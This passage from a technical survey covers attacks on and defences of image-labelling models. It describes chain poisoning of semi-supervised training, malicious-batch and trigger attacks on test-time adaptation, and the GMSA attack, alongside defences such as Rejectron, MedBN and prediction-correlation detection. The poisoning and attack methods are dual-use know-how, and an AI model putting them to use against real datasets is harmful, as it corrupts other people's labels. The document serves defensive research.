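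The bound grows in proportion to d. For inductive learners, the best bound known in 2021 grew exponentially with d, so at d = 20 the relevant factor was about a million instead of 20.

In the agnostic case, no predictor is perfect at radius 2γ. The team then computes, for each predictor, the share of labelled items that fail the first condition and the share of pool items that fail the second, and picks the predictor for which the larger share is smallest. The bound becomes

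2 × OPT + a term that shrinks in proportion to √(d/n)

where OPT is the lowest error that any predictor in the class can achieve against attacks of radius 2γ. The factor of 2 is there because the predictor can mislabel some of the originals and can also give some perturbed items a different label from their originals.

These guarantees are far too weak for a team to use on photographs. The adversarially trained network from the comparison with DiffPure mislabelled about 35% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and it would do worse at 16/255. If no predictor did better, the agnostic bound would allow 70% or more of the labels to be wrong. Neural networks also have very high VC dimensions. A network that can fit any labelling of n items has a VC dimension of at least n, which puts the realizable bound above 100%. Montasser and colleagues prove a tighter version that counts only the labellings a classifier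 can produce while staying constant around each item, but nobody has an easy way to compute that number for a large network.

The method is also impractical for neural networks, because the team would have to search for a predictor that is constant throughout thousands of balls. Montasser and colleagues suggest approximating it with adversarial training that fits the labelled set and keeps predictions stable around the pool items, but they don't test this. The certificates in the previous section can confirm this stability for one item at a time, but they don't help to choose the predictor.

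The result also assumes that the pool originals come from the same source as the labelled items, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uploads their own photographs. It doesn't cover mistakes in the hand labels either, because it assumes that these follow the same pattern as the correct pool labels. When the paper appeared, it was an open problem whether any transductive learner could match the best predictor at radius γ instead of 2γ. Montasser and colleagues note that in some problems with a VC dimension of 1, some predictor is perfect at radius γ, but every predictor fails completely at radius 2γ and their method doesn't work.

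### Attacking an annotator that retrains

An attacker who faces a transductive defence has to solve a problem with two levels:

maximise over perturbed pools U′: L( Γ(U′), U′ )

Γ(U′) is the model that the team's procedure Γ produces when given U′, and L is that model's loss on U′ with the correct labels. PGD needs the gradient of this loss, but the perturbed pool affects the loss through an entire training run. Changing the pool therefore changes the model under attack, which also varies with the random numbers used in training.

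In what Chen and colleagues call the fixed point attack, the adversary attacks the current model, runs the team's procedure on the result, attacks the new model, and repeats. They found it weak, because a pool that causes errors in one model may not cause errors in the next, which has trained on that pool.

Their Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps all the models. The attacker perturbs the pool against the first model and runs the team's procedure on it to get a second. The attacker then perturbs the pool against both models to get a third, and so on, usually for ten rounds. One version raises the models' average loss, and another raises the loss of whichever model is hardest to fool. At the end, the attacker uses the pool that did the most damage to the model trained on it. The idea is that perturbations that fool many related models will probably also fool the one the team eventually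 trains.

Chen and colleagues tested three existing ways of adapting a model to the items it has to label:

- Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) fine-tunes the network before each prediction, using the 1,024 training images most similar to the item. These include adversarially perturbed ones.
- DENT adjusts a small set of scaling parameters in an adversarially trained network so that its predictions become more confident.
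- A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains on the labelled images and the perturbed pool together. It learns internal features from which a second network can't tell which of the two sets an image came from.

The table gives accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. For the second column, the attacker ran AutoAttack on a fixed model and ignored the adaptation. The last row is Chen and colleagues' own defence.

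| Defence | Attack that ignores the adaptation | Strongest attack tested | Comparable network that doesn't adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, standard network | 94.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 77.9% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| DENT, network from Carmon and colleagues | 61.7% | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| DANN | 66.6% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial retraining with fresh randomness | 72.1% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

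RMC and DANN lose nearly all their apparent robustness unless they start from an adversarially trained network, and even then RMC does slightly worse than that network alone. DENT's real gain is about one point. It looked even better than RMC and DANN in its original evaluation, where the adapting network was 80.1% accurate when AutoAttack was applied directly to it, 23 points above the network without DENT.

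These results are only partly due to GMSA. The fixed point attack had already reduced RMC's accuracy on a standard network to 8.5%, and ordinary PGD aimed at confident mistakes lowered DENT's accuracy as much as GMSA did. GMSA made a large difference against DANN, which kept 54.0% accuracy under the fixed point attack. In the earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, however, the fixed point attack had reduced DANN's accuracy to 8.6%. On handwritten digits, both papers report about 97% accuracy under the fixed point attack and 6% under GMSA.

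DENT's accuracy also depends on which items it adapts to together. When the attacker sorted the perturbed images by class before submitting them, accuracy with the network from Carmon and colleagues fell to 51.8%, lower than the same network's accuracy without DENT. A team that has the whole pool can prevent this particular trick by shuffling the pool.

### Retraining after the pool arrives

In adversarial retraining with fresh randomness, the defence in the last row, the team waits until it has the pool and then adversarially trains a new network from scratch, using random numbers that the attacker couldn't have known. To attack this defence, Chen and colleagues trained ten networks of the same kind, perturbed the pool against all ten together, and tested the result on an eleventh. The eleventh labelled 54.1% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with 45.3% for a fixed network that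 the attacker could examine. Accuracy on clean images was similar, at 88.5% and 87.7%.

In the experiment, the new network seems to learn from the labelled set alone, so the gain comes from secrecy rather than from studying the pool. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same effect when they attacked one adversarially trained network through an independent copy. A labelling team can therefore get the benefit just by training its annotator after collecting the pool and keeping the annotator private. But the benefit is modest. With a fifth of the pool perturbed, these figures give an annotation accuracy of 81.6% for the secret network and 79.2% for the fixed one. An attacker with better methods for transferring perturbations would narrow the gap.

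The clearest attempt to learn from the perturbed pool as well is adversarial training via representation matching (ATRM), from Chen and colleagues' earlier paper. It trains adversarially on the labelled images while making their internal features resemble those of the pool images. ATRM classified 53.5% of perturbed images correctly under the strongest attack, compared with 41.1% for ordinary adversarial training under PGD. Some of that gain must come from secrecy too, since ATRM also trains after the attacker has perturbed the images. Its result is close to the 54.1% from retraining alone, but the two experiments used different networks and training settings. Running ATRM without feature matching would show what the pool contributes.

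### A guarantee against arbitrary items

All the methods above assume that each perturbed item lies close to an original. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and lets the attacker replace pool items with anything. No method could then label everything correctly, because an attacker who finds one photograph that the annotator mislabels could fill the pool with copies of it. So the annotator has to be able to abstain, and it has to look at the pool to decide when.

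Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h on the labelled set. It then looks for a second classifier in the same class that agrees with h on every labelled item but disagrees with it on as many pool items as possible. If the two disagree on more than a chosen share e of the pool, Rejectron rejects those items and repeats the search on the remaining ones. It stops when it can't find a classifier that disagrees with h on more than that share of the pool.

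In the example with cats and dogs on a line, suppose h has a threshold of 5.5 and the attacker fills half the pool with copies of one item at 5. The labelled cats end at 2 and the labelled dogs start at 9, so a threshold of 3 fits them equally well. That threshold gives all the copies the opposite label, so Rejectron rejects them. A single item at 5 would probably have kept its label, right or wrong, because one item can't raise the disagreement above e.

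The guarantee covers two error rates. The first is the share of the pool that receives a wrong label. The second is the share of the original pool, before any tampering, that the final rule would reject. If the class contains a perfect classifier and the labelled set and the pool each have n items, then with probability at least 1 − δ both rates are at most

e = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

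The first rate stays low because the perfect classifier agrees with h on every labelled item. If h had mislabelled more than a share e of the accepted pool items, the perfect classifier would have disagreed with h on every mislabelled one, and Rejectron would not have stopped. The second rate stays low because Rejectron never rejects a labelled item, and untouched pool items come from the same source as labelled ones.

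For thresholds with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, e is 15.2%, ten times the bound for attacks of limited size. Reducing it to 1.5% would require more than 150,000 labelled items and a pool just as large. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate. They also show that if the best classifier has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8), which is about 8% when η = 5%.

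There can't be a fixed limit on how much of a tampered pool Rejectron rejects, since an attacker could replace every item with random noise. But the rejected share is at most e plus the share that the attacker changed, so a team can use it to detect an attack. If Rejectron rejects 40% of the pool when e is 15%, then at least 25% of the items were replaced or altered, unless the pool originally came from a different source.

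Rejectron needs a procedure that always finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on a given dataset. In each round, it copies each of the n labelled items n + 1 times, adds each remaining pool item once with the opposite of h's label, and trains on the result. With 1,000 labelled items, that makes about a million training items. Exact training of this kind isn't available for neural networks. Even if it were, a network flexible enough to fit any labels could agree with h on every labelled item and disagree on every pool item, so Rejectron would reject the whole pool.

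### Rejection in practice

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of a second algorithm, URejectron, on images of eight handwritten lowercase letters. URejectron ignores labels. It trains a model to distinguish labelled-set images from pool images, then rejects those the model clearly identifies as coming from the pool. The attacker found one mislabelled example of each letter and added 3,000 near-copies of it to the pool, each with a single pixel changed by at most four levels out of 256. A leading method that decides on each item without looking at the rest of the pool mislabelled these copies, as any such method would if it accepted the first one. URejectron rejected most of them while accepting most of the untouched letters. So an attacker who plants near-copies to get several chances against a randomised defence also makes the attack easier to detect.

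URejectron does worse against small perturbations spread over many different images. Chen and colleagues tested it on photographs of German traffic signs, with half of the pool perturbed. It worked as intended against PGD at 8/255, but against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, it accepted many perturbed images that the classifier mislabelled. It also rejected all the ordinary images after Chen and colleagues slightly brightened them, even though the classifier still labelled 98.9% of them correctly.

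The second failure doesn't contradict the theory, which limits rejections only for unaltered items. But in practice, a team whose hand-labelled photographs came from one camera and whose pool came from another could lose most of the pool without any attack. Rejecting items that look different is not the same as rejecting items the annotator would mislabel, and small perturbations can cause many labelling errors without making the images look very different.

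### Detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them

Many papers propose annotators that look at one item at a time and abstain if it seems perturbed. A low κ, the number of PGD steps needed to change a label, could serve as such a signal. Tramèr proved in 2022 that detecting that something is wrong with an image is closely related to recovering its correct label, though detection may seem much easier. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) summarises this result.

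Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every image within ε of it, either gives the correct label or abstains. Anyone could turn this detector into a classifier that never abstains. Given an image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector labels, and returns that label. If the attacker moved the original by at most ε/2, the search will find a label, because the original is within ε/2 of the given image. The label must also be correct, because every image in the search lies within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

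So a detector that handles 90% of images at 8/255 implies a classifier that labels 90% correctly at 4/255. The search would take far too long to run, so such a detector could exist even if nobody can build the classifier by ordinary means. But if the implied classifier would be far better than any known one, the most likely explanation is that the detector's designers tested it with a weak attack. Palumbo and colleagues note that researchers have mainly used the result to cast doubt on claims about abstention.

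The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that gives the correct label everywhere within ε/2 of an original can be made to abstain on any image if it gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of that image. It will still accept the original. If it accepts an image that the attacker has moved by ε, that image has the same label as the point halfway between it and the original. That label is correct because the halfway point is within ε/2 of the original.

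Checking every image within ε/2 is usually impractical too, but a certificate from randomized smoothing covers all of them at once. A team can use these certificates to abstain less often if it accepts a higher risk of wrong labels. If the attacker can move photographs by up to 0.5 in ℓ₂ distance, the rule in the previous section keeps only labels with a certified radius above 0.5. The team could instead keep every label with a radius above 0.25. The fine-tuned annotator certifies the correct label at radius 0.25 for 79.3% of clean images, so the attacker could make the team keep a wrong label for at most 20.7% of photographs. The stricter rule reduces that maximum to 8.8% but leaves more photographs unlabelled.

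### Combining the two methods

Palumbo and colleagues use this second construction in the transductive setting. They look for a predictor that is stable within ε/3 of a point one third of the way from the original item to the observed one, and they abstain if the predictor gives a different label to any point within ε/3 of the observed item. By the same halfway argument, an item that passes this check is labelled correctly whenever the predictor is right at the one-third point. The method requires classes that are separable at radius 2ε/3, whereas Montasser and colleagues require 2ε. It could therefore tolerate perturbations three times as large for the same separation between classes.

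The table compares the three guarantees for d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Attacks covered | Classes must be separable at | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | within ε | radius 2ε | 1.5% |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | any | no particular radius | 16.9% wrong, 16.9% of originals rejected |
| Palumbo and colleagues | within ε | radius 2ε/3, if the method finds a predictor | 1.5%, not counting abstentions on perturbed items |

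The condition in the last row is serious. The team doesn't know the original, so it can't locate the one-third point, and the algorithm therefore requires a predictor that is stable within ε/3 of every point within 2ε/3 of the observed item. Together these regions cover everything within ε of the observed item, so the requirement is the same one Montasser and colleagues started with. If the classes aren't separable at radius 2ε, an attacker may be able to arrange the pool so that no predictor qualifies, and the guarantee then doesn't apply. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may find no predictor and takes too much computation, and they treat the theorem partly as a guide to designing a practical defence.

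That defence, which trains a neural network and lets it abstain, reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the strongest attacks tested, counting an abstention on a perturbed image as a success. The paper compares this with 66.6% for the best earlier defence, which never abstained. On the running example's 2,000 perturbed photographs, the earlier defence would give about 1,330 correct labels and 670 wrong ones. The new one would give about 520 wrong labels, and the other 1,480 photographs could be any mixture of correct labels and blanks. If it left 480 blank, the team would have only 1,000 correct labels, and people would have to label those 480 by hand, almost half as many as the team had labelled at the start.

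## Perturbed items that change the labels of other items

An annotator that learns from the pool can become more accurate, but each label it assigns then depends on the other items in the pool. An attacker can get a photograph mislabelled by perturbing other items and leaving the photograph itself unchanged. An annotator that finished training before the pool arrived isn't vulnerable to this attack, because it labels each photograph separately.

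Two common kinds of annotator change in response to the pool. Semi-supervised methods such as FixMatch predict labels for the pool and train on those predictions. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to each batch of new items, usually because they come from a different camera or different conditions than the training data.

### A chain of unlabelled images

Suppose an attacker wants a semi-supervised annotator to label one particular photograph of a cat, the target, as "dog". Adding copies of the target to the pool achieves nothing, because the network will guess "cat" for them too. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found a way to make the network teach itself the wrong label. The attacker picks a photograph of a dog from the hand-labelled set, the source, and adds a series of blends to the pool:

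blend(α) = (1 − α) × source + α × target

The blends run from α = 0, which is the source, to α = 1, which is the target. A colour value of 200 in the source and 40 in the target becomes 184 at α = 0.1 and 120 at α = 0.5. The attacker attaches no labels to any of these images. Training then carries the label along the chain:

1. The network learns the hand labels, including "dog" for the source.
2. Networks usually label similar images alike, and training on flipped and shifted copies strengthens this tendency. The probability of "dog" therefore also rises for the blend nearest the source.
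3. Once that probability passes the confidence threshold, the network starts training on this blend as if it were a labelled dog.
4. This raises the probability of "dog" for the next blend, and the process repeats until it reaches the target.

In one FixMatch run that Carlini tracked, the network learned the source's label after about ten epochs and began assigning it to the target at epoch 80.

Carlini compared eleven ways of spacing the blends, and the best one placed them three times as densely near the source as near the target. With too few blends near the target, the label spread only to about α = 0.9. With too few near the source, the label usually didn't spread at all, but if it got past α = 0.25, it always reached the target.

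Requiring an annotator to give stable labels doesn't prevent this attack. If 50 blends are evenly spaced, neighbouring images differ by at most 255/49, or about 5.2 levels, in any colour value, so each image lies inside its neighbour's ε-ball at the usual budget of 8/255 (8 levels). The predictor that Montasser and colleagues look for must give a single label to everything within ε of each pool item, so it would have to label the whole chain "dog", including the target. Their guarantee doesn't cover this case, because an image halfway between a dog and a cat isn't a slightly altered genuine photograph.

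### How many images the attacker needs

Carlini tested the attack on FixMatch and two similar methods, MixMatch and UDA. He used CIFAR-10, SVHN, which contains about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and STL-10, which has 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled photographs at a higher resolution. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the methods had only 40 hand-labelled images. The table shows how many of eight attacks gave the target the chosen label, for three proportions of poisoned images in the unlabelled data.

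| Dataset | Method | 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | UDA | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SVHN | UDA | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SVHN | FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| STL-10 | MixMatch | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| STL-10 | FixMatch | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Across all the experiments, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned and 91% of the time with 0.5%. Earlier attacks that planted correctly labelled images in a labelled training set needed about 1% for the same effect.

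The individual entries are rough, because seven successes out of eight could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. Carlini ran so few trials because a single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 takes 20 GPU-hours. He also ran a larger experiment with 1,600 models, halving the unlabelled data and training for a quarter as long to save time. The attack succeeded 51% of the time overall, but 85% of the time when the chosen label was "bird" or "cat" and only 25% when it was "horse". Some photographs were almost impossible to poison while others were easy, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

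In the running example's pool of 10,000 photographs, 0.1% is ten images. Carlini didn't test a chain that short, which would leave gaps of up to 28 levels between neighbours. The large experiment used about 25 poisoned images, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 experiments used about 50. On SVHN, 0.1% came to about 600 images, but the attack was no more successful there, so the share of poisoned images may matter more than their number.

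The chain is an inefficient way to ruin a dataset because it uses dozens of images to change one label, while an attacker who perturbs items directly can get one wrong label per image. It is useful to an attacker who can't alter the target or who wants to change one label and leave the rest alone. In all of Carlini's experiments, the poisoned model was as accurate as usual on other images, so a check of 500 random photographs would almost certainly miss the attack.

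The attacker also has to know at least one hand-labelled image. If the chain starts from an image that has no hand label, a blend in the middle may be the first to pass the confidence threshold, often with a third label that then spreads in both directions. Carlini partly solved this problem by adding blends between the starting image and several others of its class. With 1% of the data poisoned, all 48 attacks then gave the target a wrong label, and 24 of them gave it the label the attacker had chosen.

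An attacker who has a copy of the network that training starts from can use a much shorter chain. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that makes this network label the target "dog", then builds the chain by blending from the perturbed image back to the original. This worked in eight of ten trials with 0.1% of the data poisoned. An adversarial perturbation can therefore cause the original image to be mislabelled as well.

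### More accurate methods were easier to poison

With 250 hand labels and 0.2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely worked on four older methods, whose best accuracy was around 60%. Carlini also tested less accurate versions of the three newer methods, trained with a slightly smaller network and fewer steps. Across all the results, the attack succeeded more often against more accurate methods. He suggests that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including what an attacker has planted, and concludes that future improvements in training will probably make the problem worse.

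The pattern is clear, but its explanation is less certain. Shorter training lowers accuracy, but it also gives the wrong label less time to spread along the chain. Carlini also acknowledges that he developed the attack mainly on the newer methods and might have unintentionally adapted it to them, though he thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

The relation applies across training methods, but a given method can become both more accurate and harder to poison with more hand labels. When Carlini raised the number of labels on CIFAR-10 from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks fell from five in eight to one in eight on MixMatch, and from five in eight to two in eight on UDA. Attacks on FixMatch succeeded seven times in eight with either number of labels, so a team using FixMatch with 1,000 hand labels can't rely on them for protection.

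### Watching predictions move together

Existing defences against poisoning didn't suit this attack well. For example, retraining the finished model on clean labelled data might remove the wrong label, but teams use semi-supervised learning because they have little such data.

Carlini first tried to detect the poisoned images by inspecting them. Simple blends of two photographs lie on a straight line between them, and a search for three images on one line found the blends in under ten minutes on a GPU. But an attacker can avoid straight lines by using an image generator to turn one photograph gradually into the other, and this version of the attack succeeded in nine of ten trials with 1% of the data poisoned. Grouping similar images and deleting the largest group also removed the poisoned images, but Carlini expects this to fail if the attacker slightly shifts or recolours them.

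His main defence looks at how the network's predictions change during training. The prediction for an ordinary photograph depends a little on many others, whereas the prediction for a chain image depends almost entirely on its neighbours in the chain. When the network changes its mind about one chain image, it should therefore change its mind about the next one in the same way shortly afterwards. The defence looks for this pattern:

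1. After every epoch, record the network's class probabilities for each pool image.
2. Compute how much they changed since the previous epoch.
3. For every pair of images, compare the changes in one with the changes in the other an epoch later, by adding up the squared differences.
4. For each image, average the five lowest scores, and remove the image if the average is very low.

The table gives an invented example with the probability of "dog" for three images.

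| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain image | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Next chain image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary photograph | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The chain image's first two changes are +0.4 and +0.4. One epoch later, the next chain image makes exactly the same changes, so the score for this pair is 0. The ordinary photograph's changes over those later epochs are −0.1 and +0.3, which gives a score of 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. (The full measure covers all classes and also compares the final predictions.)

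In a typical FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, clean images averaged a score of about 0.02, and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. The two groups' scores didn't overlap in any of the tasks Carlini tried. When an attack had failed to change the target's label, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, which would be about ten photographs in the team's pool. Removing the wrongly flagged images made no significant difference to accuracy, so the main drawback is having to train twice.

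The clean images that came closest to being false alarms were near-duplicates, which naturally influence one another. A pool collected from the web, with reposted pictures and several shots of the same scene, might produce more false alarms than a curated dataset like CIFAR-10, but losing some duplicates would do little harm.

The detection rate is more doubtful because Carlini didn't design an attack to evade the defence, and he expects that somebody eventually will. An attacker might look for chain images whose predictions don't change together. The perfect separation has therefore been shown only against attackers who don't know about the defence.

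### How one image in a batch affects the others

Test-time adaptation lets an attacker influence other labels without waiting for a long training run. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put the network's internal features on a common scale. If z is the value of a feature for one image, the layer computes

z′ = (z − μ) / σ

where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation. Networks normally use fixed values of μ and σ from training. These no longer fit if the new photographs are darker or blurrier than the training images. The simplest form of test-time adaptation therefore recalculates μ and σ from each incoming batch. Most other methods do this too and also adjust a few of the network's parameters, for example to make its predictions on the batch more confident.

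After this change, every image in the batch affects μ and σ, and therefore z′ for every other image. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia et al., 2023) turns this into an attack. The attacker runs PGD on a few malicious images, but computes the loss on an untouched target image in the same batch. Each step changes the malicious images so that the new μ and σ push the target towards the attacker's chosen label. The attacker knows the network's parameters and can see the whole batch, as a malicious insider might, but doesn't need to know which adaptation method is in use.

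Wu and colleagues tested batches of 200 images from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which add noise, blur, snow and similar effects to the standard datasets. When only μ and σ adapted, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) caused the target to receive the chosen label in 26% of trials on CIFAR-10-C and 99% on ImageNet-C. Using 40 malicious images raised the CIFAR-10-C rate to 93%. On ImageNet-C, other adaptation methods were only slightly harder to attack, and ten malicious images succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials.

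In these tests, the malicious images could look like anything. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to 8/255, the attack still succeeded almost every time on ImageNet-C with 32 malicious images.

The same method can cause errors throughout the batch. With 40 malicious images, the error rate on untouched CIFAR-10-C images rose from 10.7% to 28.0%. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate from 47.8% to 79.0%. An attacker who wants to avoid notice can add a penalty for changing other labels. On CIFAR-10-C, this kept the attack's success rate above 75% while lowering accuracy on the other untouched images by about two points.

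If a fifth of the running example's pool were malicious, random batches of 200 would contain about 40 malicious photographs, the same number as in the CIFAR-10-C tests. An attack as damaging as in those tests would mislabel about 1,400 more of the 8,000 untouched photographs. But Wu and colleagues' attacker tailors the malicious images to the other images in the batch. Shuffling the pool after it arrives prevents this tailoring, and also prevents the attack on DENT that sorts images by class.

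Wu and colleagues also tested several defences. Starting from an adversarially trained network reduced the success rate of an attack with eight malicious images on ImageNet-C by about 80%, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. They then mixed the statistics, giving 60% of the weight to the values of μ and σ from training, which the attacker can't affect. With an adversarially trained network, this reduced the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images to about 20% without losing the accuracy gained from adaptation. Using only the training values in the last few layers, where the attack shifts the statistics most, helped further. They warn that an attack with more malicious images may still succeed.

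### Replacing the mean with a median

The mean is easy to manipulate because a single extreme value can move it any distance. Suppose one feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 across a batch of five images. The attacker controls the last image and changes its value to 15. The table shows the effect on the untouched image whose value is 4.

| Values | Centre used | Centre | σ | The 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
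| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | mean | 3 | 1.41 | +0.71 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 15 | mean | 5 | 5.10 | −0.20 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 15 | median | 3 | 5.48 | +0.18 |

With the mean, the attack moves the untouched image from above the centre to below it, so the signal to later layers changes sign. Using the median instead keeps the centre at 3, even if the attacker raises the last value to a million. But the attack still increases σ, which shrinks the signal from +0.71 to +0.18.

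Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) use this idea as a defence in *MedBN*, which replaces μ with the batch median and measures σ around that median. They prove that one malicious value can move a mean without limit, whereas the median stays within the range of the untouched values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. The proof doesn't cover σ, which still uses an average. They also tried using a median for σ, which gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy.

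The table compares the two versions under Wu and colleagues' attack on a network that adapts only its batch-normalisation statistics. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch for CIFAR-10-C and 10% for ImageNet-C. The effects added to the images were stronger than in Wu and colleagues' tests, so the error rates without an attack are higher than in those tests.

| Measure | Centre used | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
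|---|---|---|---|
| Target gets the chosen label | mean | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Target gets the chosen label | median | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Errors on untouched images, no attack | mean | 14.9% | 66.6% |
| Errors on untouched images, no attack | median | 15.2% | 69.6% |
| Errors on untouched images, attack on whole batch | mean | 31.0% | 81.5% |
| Errors on untouched images, attack on whole batch | median | 22.3% | 69.7% |

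On ImageNet-C, MedBN removes nearly all the damage but adds three percentage points of error even when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10-C, it adds almost no error without an attack, but the attack on the whole batch still adds seven points, compared with 16 when using the mean. MedBN becomes less effective as the attacker's share grows. With 80 malicious images out of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, the target got the attacker's chosen label 38% of the time, compared with 99% when using the mean.

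A simpler defence starts with the training values of μ and σ and lets each new batch change them only gradually. On CIFAR-10-C it did about as well as MedBN, reducing the attack's success rate to 18.2%, and using both defences reduced it to 8.7%. On ImageNet-C the success rate was 11.0% with the simpler defence and 0.4% with MedBN.

Filtering out images with low-confidence predictions, as some adaptation methods do, helps much less. Park and colleagues found that the network's predictions for malicious images were mostly confident. When 20% of the batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filter were malicious.

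Park and colleagues' attacker knew about MedBN and computed the attack through it. They also tried an adaptive attack that kept the median of the malicious images close to that of the untouched ones. The adaptive attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack on the same defended model, so its result is weak evidence of how often a better attack would succeed. Gradient-based attacks have particular difficulty with MedBN because a small change to any value other than the middle one leaves the median unchanged, so the attacker gets no gradient from it.

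### Images that carry a trigger

A backdoor attack makes a model give a chosen label to any image that contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and label other images normally. Such an attack could affect far more pool items than a chain aimed at a single photograph, but Carlini leaves backdoors out of his study. Attackers usually create a backdoor by tampering with the training data or the model itself. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, get a similar effect from a clean model by manipulating the data it adapts to.

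In this attack, several people share a labelling service. The attacker submits images to it but can't see anyone else's. The attacker has a copy of the original network, perhaps because it is public, but doesn't know how the service adapts it. Other people's images acquire the trigger outside the service, for example because the attacker has put a sticker on an object that they photograph.

The attacker can't see the real batch, so they optimise the perturbations on their own images. In each of 500 rounds, the attacker splits these images at random into three groups. The first group receives the trigger and stands in for the victims' images, the second stands in for ordinary images, and the third carries the perturbations that the attacker will submit. The attacker then adjusts the perturbations, within a limit of 16/255, to push the triggered images towards the chosen label while keeping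 the predictions for ordinary images unchanged.

These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the rounds. When Nguyen and Nguyen added the two losses, the attack succeeded only 38% of the time. They therefore prioritized the wrong label and allowed only limited adjustments for the ordinary images, which raised the success rate to 91% in the same test.

Across three datasets, five adaptation methods and two kinds of trigger, between 67% and 97% of the triggered images got the chosen label. Without the attack, fewer than 4% did. The frequency of each label stayed close to normal, so a team that only watches for a surge in "dog" labels would probably miss the attack. An almost invisible trigger that slightly warps the image also worked.

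Nguyen and Nguyen describe the attack as strongly robust against existing defences. The table gives the CIFAR-10-C results. The ranges cover different adaptation methods and, except in the third row, both triggers.

| Defence | Triggered images given the chosen label |
|---|---|
| None | 79–96% |
| MedBN | 72–84% |
| Removing the trigger from images (patch trigger only) | 51–66% |
| Averaging the network's parameters over time | about 13% |
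| Averaging, after the attacker adds blurred, cropped and flipped copies | about 41% |

They explain the MedBN result by saying that they compute the perturbations on the original network, which uses means and gives useful gradients, and that the resulting shifts carry over to the medians. This is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in Park and colleagues' evaluation. But the attacker in these tests supplied half of every batch, and MedBN's guarantee holds only below half. The result therefore doesn't show whether MedBN would fail against an attacker with 10% or 20% of the batch.

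Even without a defence, the attack succeeds less often when the attacker's share of a batch is smaller. The average success rate was about 60% when that share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when it was near 10% in most batches. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that very small shares remain a problem for the attack.

Averaging the parameters was a much better defence than MedBN in these tests. However, a simple change to the attack raised its success rate against averaging from 13% to 41%, and Nguyen and Nguyen didn't optimise the attack against averaging, so a stronger attack might be possible. Even so, 41% is less than half the success rate they achieved with no defence, so it is too strong to say that the attack withstands existing defences.

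### What the attacker must control and what the team can see

A chain and a batch attack require different kinds of access and leave different traces.

| | Chain in semi-supervised training | Malicious images in test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Share the attacker controls | 0.1% to 0.5% of the unlabelled data | about 5% to 20% of the target's batch, or up to half for triggers |
| What the attacker knows | the target and preferably one hand-labelled image | the original network and, unless using a trigger, the rest of the batch |
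| Labels that change | one chosen image per chain | one chosen image, the whole batch, or all images with the trigger |
| Traces the team can look for | related images whose predictions change in step | unusual batch statistics, and labels that change with the batch |

The order in which the team processes its pool affects only the batch attack. If the team labels photographs in the order they arrive, an attacker may need only 40 malicious images uploaded at about the same time as the target. If it draws batches of 200 at random, the attacker needs about 2,000 in the pool to average 40 in the target's batch. Shuffling doesn't stop a chain, because semi-supervised training goes through the pool many times and the chain images don't have to appear together.

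A team using test-time adaptation can also label the pool several times with different random batches and have a person check any photograph whose label changes. None of these papers tests this check. It should catch malicious images that work only alongside particular photographs, but an attack that shifts every batch in the same direction, as the trigger attack is meant to, could produce the same wrong label each time. Comparing the adapted network's labels with the original network's might expose that attack, but the two will also disagree on many photographs where adaptation has corrected a mistake.

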